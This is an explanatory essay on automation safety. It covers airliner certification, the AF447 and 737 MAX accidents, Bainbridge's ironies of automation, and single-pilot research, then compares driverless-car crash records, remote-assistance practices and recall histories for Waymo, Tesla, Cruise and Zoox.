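Regulators require any system failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one per billion flight hours. They derived this figure fairly roughly from the accident rate when they developed the rule. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed an aircraft's systems together to cause one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

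Less serious failures may happen more often:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slight extra work for the crew | 1 per 1,000 hours | D |
| Major: smaller safety margins or a significant rise in workload | 1 per 100,000 hours | C |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, perhaps with a few deaths | 1 per 10 million hours | B |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 per billion hours | A |

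To allocate these rates to components, engineers draw a fault tree, which traces each dangerous outcome to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They add the probabilities of faults that could each cause the outcome alone, and multiply the probabilities of independent faults that must coincide. If a catastrophe requires two units to fail in the same hour, each unit can therefore fail about once per 32,000 hours. Regulators also want no single failure to be able to cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

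The multiplication works only if someone notices the first fault. Suppose one of those two units is a backup that mechanics inspect every 1,000 hours, and any fault stays hidden until the next inspection. The backup will be broken about 1.6% of the time, and the pair will fail about once per two million hours, which is 500 times the acceptable rate. This is why aircraft systems test themselves so often, and why maintenance intervals are part of the safety calculation.

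Software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate, and testing can't demonstrate a rate as low as one failure per billion hours. The industry standard, DO-178C (2011), instead requires more checking the more harm an error could do. Level D software must meet 26 objectives, while Level A, the most critical, must meet 71, many of them checked by someone other than the person who did the work. Developers must trace every requirement to code and every piece of code to a requirement. For Level A, they must also show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. For example, if software deploys a brake only when the wheels are turning and bearing the aircraft's weight, tests must show that the brake doesn't deploy if either condition is missing.

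All this is good evidence that the code meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. The "major" category is a particular weak point, since engineers often classify a failure as "major" because they assume the crew will deal with it. That assumption was wrong in two of the best-known accidents involving automation.

### Air France 447: the autopilot hands over

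On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, describes what happened. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their usual protection against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

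The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but by then the aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept making nose-up inputs, although recovery required nose-down ones. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

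The displays made the problem harder to understand. Several computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but the crew received no message about it. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings of the wing's angle as invalid. When the copilot later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning came back, so he could easily have concluded that he had just made things worse.

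The two pilots on flight 447 do not seem to have been unusually weak. Neither copilot had any training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude, and BEA found that crews in 17 similar events also rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Many of those crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. They survived, so the human fallback often worked, although perhaps because they did little rather than because they diagnosed the fault.

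The aircraft had three airspeed probes, but this redundancy gave limited protection because the same cloud could block them all. Although the probes exceeded the certification standard, that standard did not cover the conditions in which most known cases of lost airspeed in cruise had happened.

Air France replaced the type of probe involved across its A330 and A340 fleet within two weeks and later fitted another manufacturer's probes. EASA, the European regulator, banned the old type from these aircraft and began work on tests that included ice crystals. Probe icing counts as contained because these changes make the original fault less likely but don't rule out every blockage. Mishandling by the crew also counts as contained. Airlines now try to prevent it with simulator sessions on lost airspeed and high-altitude stalls.

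Regulators had classed a loss of airspeed data as "major", but BEA concluded that the accident did not support the rating's assumptions about pilots. EASA's test pilots then repeated the failure in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the rating. This is rather weak reassurance, because test pilots who expect the failure can't reproduce the surprise of an ordinary crew at night over the Atlantic.

Responsibility for the AF447 crash is still in dispute. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. It held that they should have acted sooner on the known risks of probe icing and poor training, according to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*. Airbus (2026) is appealing and points out that the public prosecutor had argued against a conviction.

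### The 737 MAX: automation acts on false data

The autopilot on flight 447 disconnected when its data became inconsistent, but a different kind of system on Boeing's 737 MAX kept acting on false data. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings made it too easy to pull the nose up further near a stall. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, a pilot who knew about this quirk could fly the aircraft perfectly well near a stall, but its handling there was not acceptable under the certification rules. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing at a steep angle to the airflow.

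The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Five months later a similar malfunction caused another MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing 157, and regulators grounded the MAX.

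Three design choices made a false reading deadly, and the US regulator listed each as a separate safety issue (FAA, 2020). MCAS relied on a single sensor, it could reset and activate again after the pilots corrected it, and it could move the horizontal tail so far that the pilots struggled to hold the nose up.

Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as "major". In line with FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the assumptions about crew response were incorrect and inconsistent with the "major" rating. If engineers had rated the failure as catastrophic, the rule against single failures should have excluded a one-sensor design. The assumption about pilots therefore also affected how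 much redundancy the hardware had.

MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per event, and can't push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column alone, according to Boeing's *737 Updates*. If the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS ignores them, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. A two-channel autopilot has the same fail-passive design. Two sensors are enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without it, whereas an aircraft landing in fog needs its autopilot.

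The failure in which one bad sensor triggers repeated nose-down commands appears to have been removed. Engineers know the cause, the new design blocks it at several points, and no crash of this kind occurred in the first four years after the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Extra training and an alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree only contain the broader problem of crews misunderstanding what the automation is doing.

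### Why people are poor at rare takeovers

Both accidents fit an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly about chemical plants and other industrial processes. She wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave the parts they can't automate to people, and those tend to be the hardest parts. The operator then has to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

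People can't watch well for long when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

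Taking over from an autopilot is difficult because manual skills fade without practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have only a beginner's manual skills. In the six months before the accident, the copilot flying Air France 447 had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings and 18 take-offs. Long-haul crews log most of their hours monitoring the autopilot in cruise, so total flying time is a poor measure of a pilot's practice at the controls.

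A person who takes over also needs to know the current state of the system. Bainbridge notes that manual plant operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act in seconds can't do that. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but the opposite is likely.

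Her remedies include regular manual control, practice in simulators, and automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing problem. If operators would still have too little time to react, she wants a reliable automatic response. If designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the process at all. Operators can't rehearse unforeseen faults in a simulator, so she wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults.

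Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. Greater reliability thus erodes pilots' skills, an effect that a simple count of automation failures leaves out. Suppose engineers cut the number of handovers to pilots tenfold, but pilots with less practice are three times as likely to mishandle each one. Accidents from mishandled handovers would still fall by 70%, but a forecast that assumed pilots stayed equally good would predict a 90% fall.

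Her argument shows that engineers shouldn't enter "the pilot will intervene" in a fault tree as though the pilot were a component with a fixed failure rate. It doesn't follow that people are useless as a fallback, since all 17 crews in the BEA's comparison survived.

### Emergency landings and smaller crews

Garmin, an American avionics company, has built a system that can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help. Passengers can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It then chooses an airport, radios controllers in a synthetic voice, flies the approach and stops on the runway. The US regulator first certified it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

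Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system activated automatically. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the pilots were conscious but left it engaged because flying conditions were complex. The plane landed safely near Denver. The system announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated, though the operator later said neither pilot was, according to Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*.

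One success is weak evidence that Autoland is reliable, so most of the evidence has to come from certification tests. But Autoland doesn't need to be as reliable as an airline autopilot to be useful. If the only pilot has collapsed, a system that lands safely 99% of the time would save nearly everyone who would otherwise die, while an airline with the same success rate on routine flights would lose several aircraft a day.

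Airlines would gain more from automation that let them use fewer pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), prepared for EASA, used a survey, interviews and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators to compare this with normal two-pilot flying. It concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

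The main difficulties had little to do with steering the aircraft:

- **Noticing that a pilot is unwell.** In an earlier simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague. No available instrument detects every kind, and a lack of activity is a poor clue, because a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods in cruise.
- **Catching mistakes.** In one simulated emergency, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and corrected it only when the other pilot returned and they went through the decision together.
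- **Waking the second pilot.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have as little as 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.
- **Staying alert.** Four-fifths of the crews in one experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

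The experiments also tested periods of 150 minutes, although healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more often than that on average.

These findings don't show that the plan is unsafe. The sleep experiment included few pilots and found no effect of grogginess on crew performance. Manufacturers also hadn't given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems they intend to provide, so the study couldn't judge how well those would work. EASA used today's cockpits as its reference, and AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it goes further. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues that automation can't make up for a missing pilot. Manufacturers have sales at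 stake and IFALPA's members have jobs at stake, but the EASA study gives the pilots' position some independent support.

Autopilots have long been able to do much of the flying, but they have not replaced the second pilot, who also watches the first, questions decisions and handles situations that no procedure covers. It is hard to certify a system for these tasks because they are hard to specify.

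### How far the example applies elsewhere

Aviation's methods for dealing with hardware faults should transfer well. A driverless car can have a second braking system and a second power supply, and its engineers can use fault trees to find single points of failure. Independent accident investigation would transfer too. Regulators ordered changes to whole fleets after both accidents, so one aircraft's failure led to repairs on thousands of others.

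A larger difference is that airliners operate in a more controlled environment than cars. Controllers keep them miles apart, pilots file their routes in advance, and automatic landings take place on surveyed runways equipped with special transmitters. City streets contain roadworks, as well as cyclists and children whose routes aren't known in advance. Cars can usually stop, however, which is an important advantage. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying until it lands.

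Airline pilots are also a much better human fallback than most products have. They hold a licence for the type of aircraft they fly, practise emergencies in simulators, and have a colleague beside them. In cruise, they usually have minutes to work out a problem. If trained crews still mishandle rare takeovers from the autopilot, an untrained car owner who is reading a book will probably do no better with ten seconds' notice.

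Aviation also has little experience certifying learned software. Under DO-178C, engineers trace code back to written requirements, but nobody can do this for each of a neural network's millions of weights. Developers have to argue from the training data, the operating domain and the test results instead. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, since engineers can at least test a fixed model before approving it. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed guidance for trustworthy AI in aviation. Such guidance may make small, well-bounded uses practical, such as a model that recognises runways while a conventional system checks its output, but it won't by itself supply evidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours.

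Airlines have also had less reason than other industries to remove people. They spread the cost of a second pilot over perhaps 180 passengers, but a taxi company that keeps a safety driver in every car saves nothing on drivers. Autopilots spread through the world's airlines under pilots' supervision, and after more than a century they still haven't reached mass deployment without it. A robotaxi company can't make money with supervised cars, so its system has to handle the situations that airlines have been able to leave to their crews.

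## How far have driverless cars come, and how much human help do they need?

Waymo's taxis cover about four million miles a week with nobody at the wheel, and they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. But the cars' software still requests advice from remote workers when it can't interpret a situation, and neither Waymo nor its main competitors will disclose how often that happens.

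### From an empty motorway to a taxi service

In 1987 a van equipped by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team drove itself along an empty stretch of motorway at about 60 miles per hour, using cameras to follow the lane. Twenty years later DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars on the streets of a disused air base in California. Six of the 11 finalists finished the course, which they shared with cars driven by professionals. Google started a driverless-car project soon afterwards.

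| Year | Event | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Dickmanns's van drives itself on a motorway | – |
| 2007 | Six cars finish the DARPA Urban Challenge | 20 |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo | 2 |
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix | 11 |
| 2026 | Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week | 6 |

The dates for Google and Phoenix come from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and the last figure comes from a November 2026 Fortune report. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo was operating in 11 US cities by July.

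The first supervised product came about 28 years after the first demonstration, if Tesla's Autopilot of 2015 counts as the first. The first public unsupervised service followed five years later. However, Dickmanns had demonstrated only motorway driving. The Urban Challenge was much closer to city driving, and it took place 13 years before that service. Mass deployment is still a long way off. Waymo accounts for roughly one in 16,000 of the approximately 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

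### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
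| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At these rates, Waymo had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault and count an injured cyclist the same as an injured passenger. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour contributed, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either.

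The unit is crashed vehicles per mile, which critics can easily confuse with crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts only its own cars and their miles, so its rate should be compared with crashed vehicles per mile. Comparing it with crashes per mile would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

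Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so including them would have lowered the benchmark unfairly, but leaving them out means the results are no evidence about freeway driving. The researchers then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crowded streets have more crashes. Location makes a large difference, with an injury benchmark of 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

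Police records miss many human crashes. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, but it requires driverless car companies to report theirs. Waymo's researchers raise the human benchmark for injury crashes to compensate. If they do this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. They don't adjust the benchmarks for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so any unreported human crashes of those kinds make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

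Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals by treating crashes as random events with a constant average rate. For 182 injury crashes, this method gives a reduction of roughly 79% to 85%. The serious-injury figure appears to be based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. These intervals account for chance but not for mistakes in the benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

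### Do other researchers find the same?

Waymo runs this study and has an interest in the result. But the crash reports are public, and a peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. To account for unreported human crashes, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the driverless car companies' reports and set aside crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported to the police, rather than adding estimated crashes to the human total. They tried not to count a crash as serious merely because it broke an expensive sensor.

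Of 736 crashes between July 2021 and the end of 2024, 159 passed this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%). For crashes that caused an injury, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo itself reported.

The agreement is weaker within cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, while the rates in the IIHS study imply about 76% fewer. The human rate that Teoh and colleagues found there, 1.27 per million miles, is about a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark gives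 more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo does much better than human drivers on both benchmarks, but the size of its advantage depends a good deal on which one is used.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety features explain little of Waymo's advantage.

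Driverless cars also differ from human drivers in the kinds of crashes they have. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, according to Teoh and colleagues, though this figure rests on two crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all the companies that report to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they were hit, while driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that Waymo's record is partly due to the absence of drunkenness, distraction and, as far as he knows, speeding.

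### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would almost never have so few crashes by chance. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* objects that 89 Waymo crashes are too few to compare with more than 24 million human ones, but a small count can support a reliable comparison when the difference is large.

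The objection is stronger for smaller categories. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed about 3% more often than human drivers in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag notes that it had driven only about 555,000 miles there, which amounts to two crashes at the reported rate. They also found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, based on three crashes. With many more miles driven, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin and 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes overall.

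Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. The companies reported no fatal crash during the IIHS study period. But at the human rate in that study, a fleet would be in about one fatal crash per 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of avoiding any over that distance. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

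Another objection is that an empty car has no one inside to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed. Jang found that 66% of comparable human crashes caused an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes and 44% of those with a passenger on board. By that estimate, empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is a good reply, because empty cars make crashes less harmful but can't explain why there are so many fewer of them.

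The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would have a smaller advantage over sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The average driver is the right comparison for estimating how crashes would change if Waymo replaced a typical mile of city driving, but is less suitable for deciding whether a driverless car is as good as it should be.

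Jacobs points out that Waymo tends to use slower streets. About half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo's weighting by district should correct for some of this, but it can't correct for differences between streets in the same district or for the time of day. The benchmark cities also have little snow.

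These results don't necessarily apply to other companies. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, didn't publish the mileage Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate its crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### Few injuries but frequent obstruction

Waymo's cars have a low injury rate, but they still fail in other ways. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of them stalling at San Francisco junctions during a blackout and obstructing emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to move a stalled Waymo. The city's school district also reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars breaking the rules around school buses. Waymo responded with a recall, but further cases followed.

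A fleet can have a low injury rate and still block roads often, because a stalled car seldom injures anyone. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives four million miles a week has about three injury crashes in that time. If one ride in 10,000 ended with a car stuck in the road, a service with 500,000 weekly rides would cause 50 obstructions a week. The public would see far more obstructions than injuries, and doubling the obstructions would hardly change the injury rate.

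Some of these failures also result from caution. Engineers can make a car stop whenever it is unsure, which turns a possible collision into a delay. The delay is usually harmless but can be dangerous if the car blocks an ambulance, and injury statistics would not include a patient who reached hospital too late. Illegally passing a school bus is a different kind of problem. Most such passes injure no one, but each puts a child at risk, so a few dozen without an injury are weak evidence that they are safe.

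A blackout leaves hundreds of cars facing dark traffic lights at once. If each car requests help, a support team large enough for a normal evening will quickly fall behind. The average rate of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many people the service needs.

### How a remote worker helps

The details vary between companies, but a typical request for help goes like this:

1. The car meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, and slows down or stops.
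2. It sends camera images to a remote worker, often with a question or a proposed route.
3. The worker answers the question, approves the route or suggests another one.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and then follows or rejects it.

Waymo's remote workers don't watch the cars continuously. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) gives a typical delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction for workers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, and a worker also needs time to look at the images and decide. Remote assistance therefore can't save a pedestrian who steps out in front of a moving car. The software has to avoid that collision by itself, so the crash record is good evidence of how well it handles sudden hazards.

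Advice from remote workers can still cause a dangerous mistake. In the Austin school-bus case that federal accident investigators examined, a Waymo car sent a query to a worker in Michigan about whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were out. Every company that Senator Edward Markey questioned about remote assistance in 2026 told him that its software would reject dangerous advice. In this case the software could not do so, presumably because it couldn't determine the answer itself.

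### How often do the cars ask?

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he wrote to (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) declined to disclose how often people help their cars. May Mobility replied that the numbers could mislead because companies don't measure help in a standard way. That is a fair reason to be careful when ranking companies, but a weak reason for a company not to disclose how its own number has changed over time.

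Motional came closest to giving a figure. According to its letter to Markey, about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. This suggests that engineers have greatly reduced one kind of request, but a share of all requests doesn't show how much the total has fallen.

Waymo has disclosed that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars gave over 400,000 rides a week. If 70 agents are on duty around the clock, they have at most 106 seconds of working time per ride. If a typical request takes 30 seconds, agents who never paused could answer more than three requests per ride, while agents who were busy a tenth of the time would answer about one every three rides. The agents therefore can't be supervising every car constantly, but they could be helping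 anywhere from occasionally to fairly often.

The number of times Waymo's cars request human help could overstate how much they need it. *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, from Particle News, reports Waymo's statement that its software resolves most requests before a person responds. To judge how well the cars could operate without human help, researchers would need to know how many rides would have failed if nobody had answered.

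Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that these services are not what companies promised. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he lists three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote workers who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. He adds that his own company's warehouse robots work without remote staff, although a warehouse is a much easier place than a city.

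His objection is right about labour. A company that needs someone to close a car door has not automated everything a taxi driver does, and a forecast of taxis that need no people has not yet come true. The objection is weaker as a claim about driving. SAE International's definition of Level 4 allows people to advise the car as long as it can reach a safe stop by itself, and one agent for 43 cars is far less human help than a driver in each. Waymo's cars are driverless in the sense that matters most for crashes, but the service still depends on people as a backup.

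### Tesla's much smaller record

Tesla's robotaxis detect their surroundings with cameras, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar. Tesla's service opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and the company has since run some cars without them. In July 2026, Tesla reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than a day.

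Even if "zero notable incidents" meant no police-reportable crashes at all, 380,000 miles would prove little. At the human rate in the IIHS study, a fleet would average about 1.5 such crashes over that distance, with a 21% chance of none. At Waymo's rate, the chance of none would be 61%. The 95% upper bound on Tesla's crash rate would be about eight per million miles, twice the human rate. The record so far is too short to show whether Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's or more dangerous than human drivers. It is also too short to count as evidence for or against relying on cameras.

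Tesla also uses teleoperation, which most of its rivals avoid. TechSpot reports that Tesla told Markey it was a last resort. Operators can take control when a car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can drive it at up to 10 miles per hour if the automated system grants them access. Waymo comes closest to this with its US response team, the only group that could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

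Remote operators who take over from driverless cars can cause crashes themselves. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two such crashes in Austin, both at low speed, with a monitor in the car and no passengers. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 an operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Two crashes are too few to estimate a crash rate, particularly as nobody outside Tesla knows how often its operators drive.

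The service was also hard to use. According to Engadget, a Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. Long waits matter to anyone deciding whether to give up their car, even though they don't count as crashes or incidents.

### China and lorries

Baidu, the Chinese internet company, also operates at Waymo's scale. It reported that its Apollo Go service gave more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in its busiest week of October 2025. This is good evidence that a second company can run a large service, but it doesn't show that the service is safe. To check that, researchers would need crash reports and mileage data as detailed as Waymo's.

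The evidence on driverless lorries is thinner. Aurora, which runs them on US freeways, has remote staff in Texas and Pennsylvania who can send guidance to a lorry but can't steer it. If nobody answers a request for help, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Stopping safely is harder for a lorry at freeway speed than for a taxi on a city street, so this fallback is a demanding part of the design. Aurora's reply doesn't include mileage, crash counts or how often the lorries need assistance, so we can't tell from it how often the system fails.

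## Which driving failures have fixes removed, and which have come back?

When a company decides that its driverless cars have a safety defect, it files a recall report with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars rarely go to a garage, because the company owns them and can update their software remotely, often before filing. The report describes the defect, the remedy and the main dates, so these reports are the best public record of the failures that engineers have tried to fix. But the company supplies the information itself, usually too early to know whether the remedy will last.

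The table covers eight failures of cars run by Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Fixes appear to have removed only one of them, and two came back after Waymo had updated all the affected cars.

| Failure | Cause given | Remedy | What happened next | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains (Waymo, 2022–24) | Faulty detection or response | Software update, late 2024 | NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025 | Probably removed |
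| Passing stopped school buses (Waymo, 2025–26) | A rule against holding up priority vehicles | Software update, November 2025 | Violations continued; Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 | Contained |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (Waymo, 2026) | Wrong priorities, or failure to recognise roadworks | Software update, June 2026 | Returned by October; cars now stay off freeways | Contained |
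| Driving into floodwater (Waymo, 2026) | Car slowed but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive | Waymo began work on a final remedy | Contained |
| Moving off against a police signal (Waymo, 2026) | Traffic hid the officer | Software update, September to November 2026 | Too recent to judge | Contained |
| Blocking junctions in a power cut (Waymo, 2025) | Backlog of requests for human confirmation | Information about power cuts sent to cars | Effect unknown | Contained |
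| Entering a smoky fire scene (Zoox, 2026) | Software did not detect heavy smoke | Software update, July 2026 | Too few cars to judge | Contained |
| Dragging a pedestrian (Cruise, 2023) | Software mistook the collision for a side impact | Update to supervised test cars | Cruise closed | Never tested in service |

### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or responded to them. It was already working on the problem when NHTSA began to investigate in May 2024. Waymo says an update that reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

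Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed the case after 14 months, citing this recall, an earlier one about a utility pole and its own analysis of the data. Waymo's later record is also encouraging. Its cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 and roughly 220 million more by the end of June 2026. At the old rate, they would have hit about 70 more barriers in those additional miles. That many collisions would probably have attracted attention, although a few might not have, and none of Waymo's five later recalls concerns barriers. Researchers could settle the question by counting barrier collisions in the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA.

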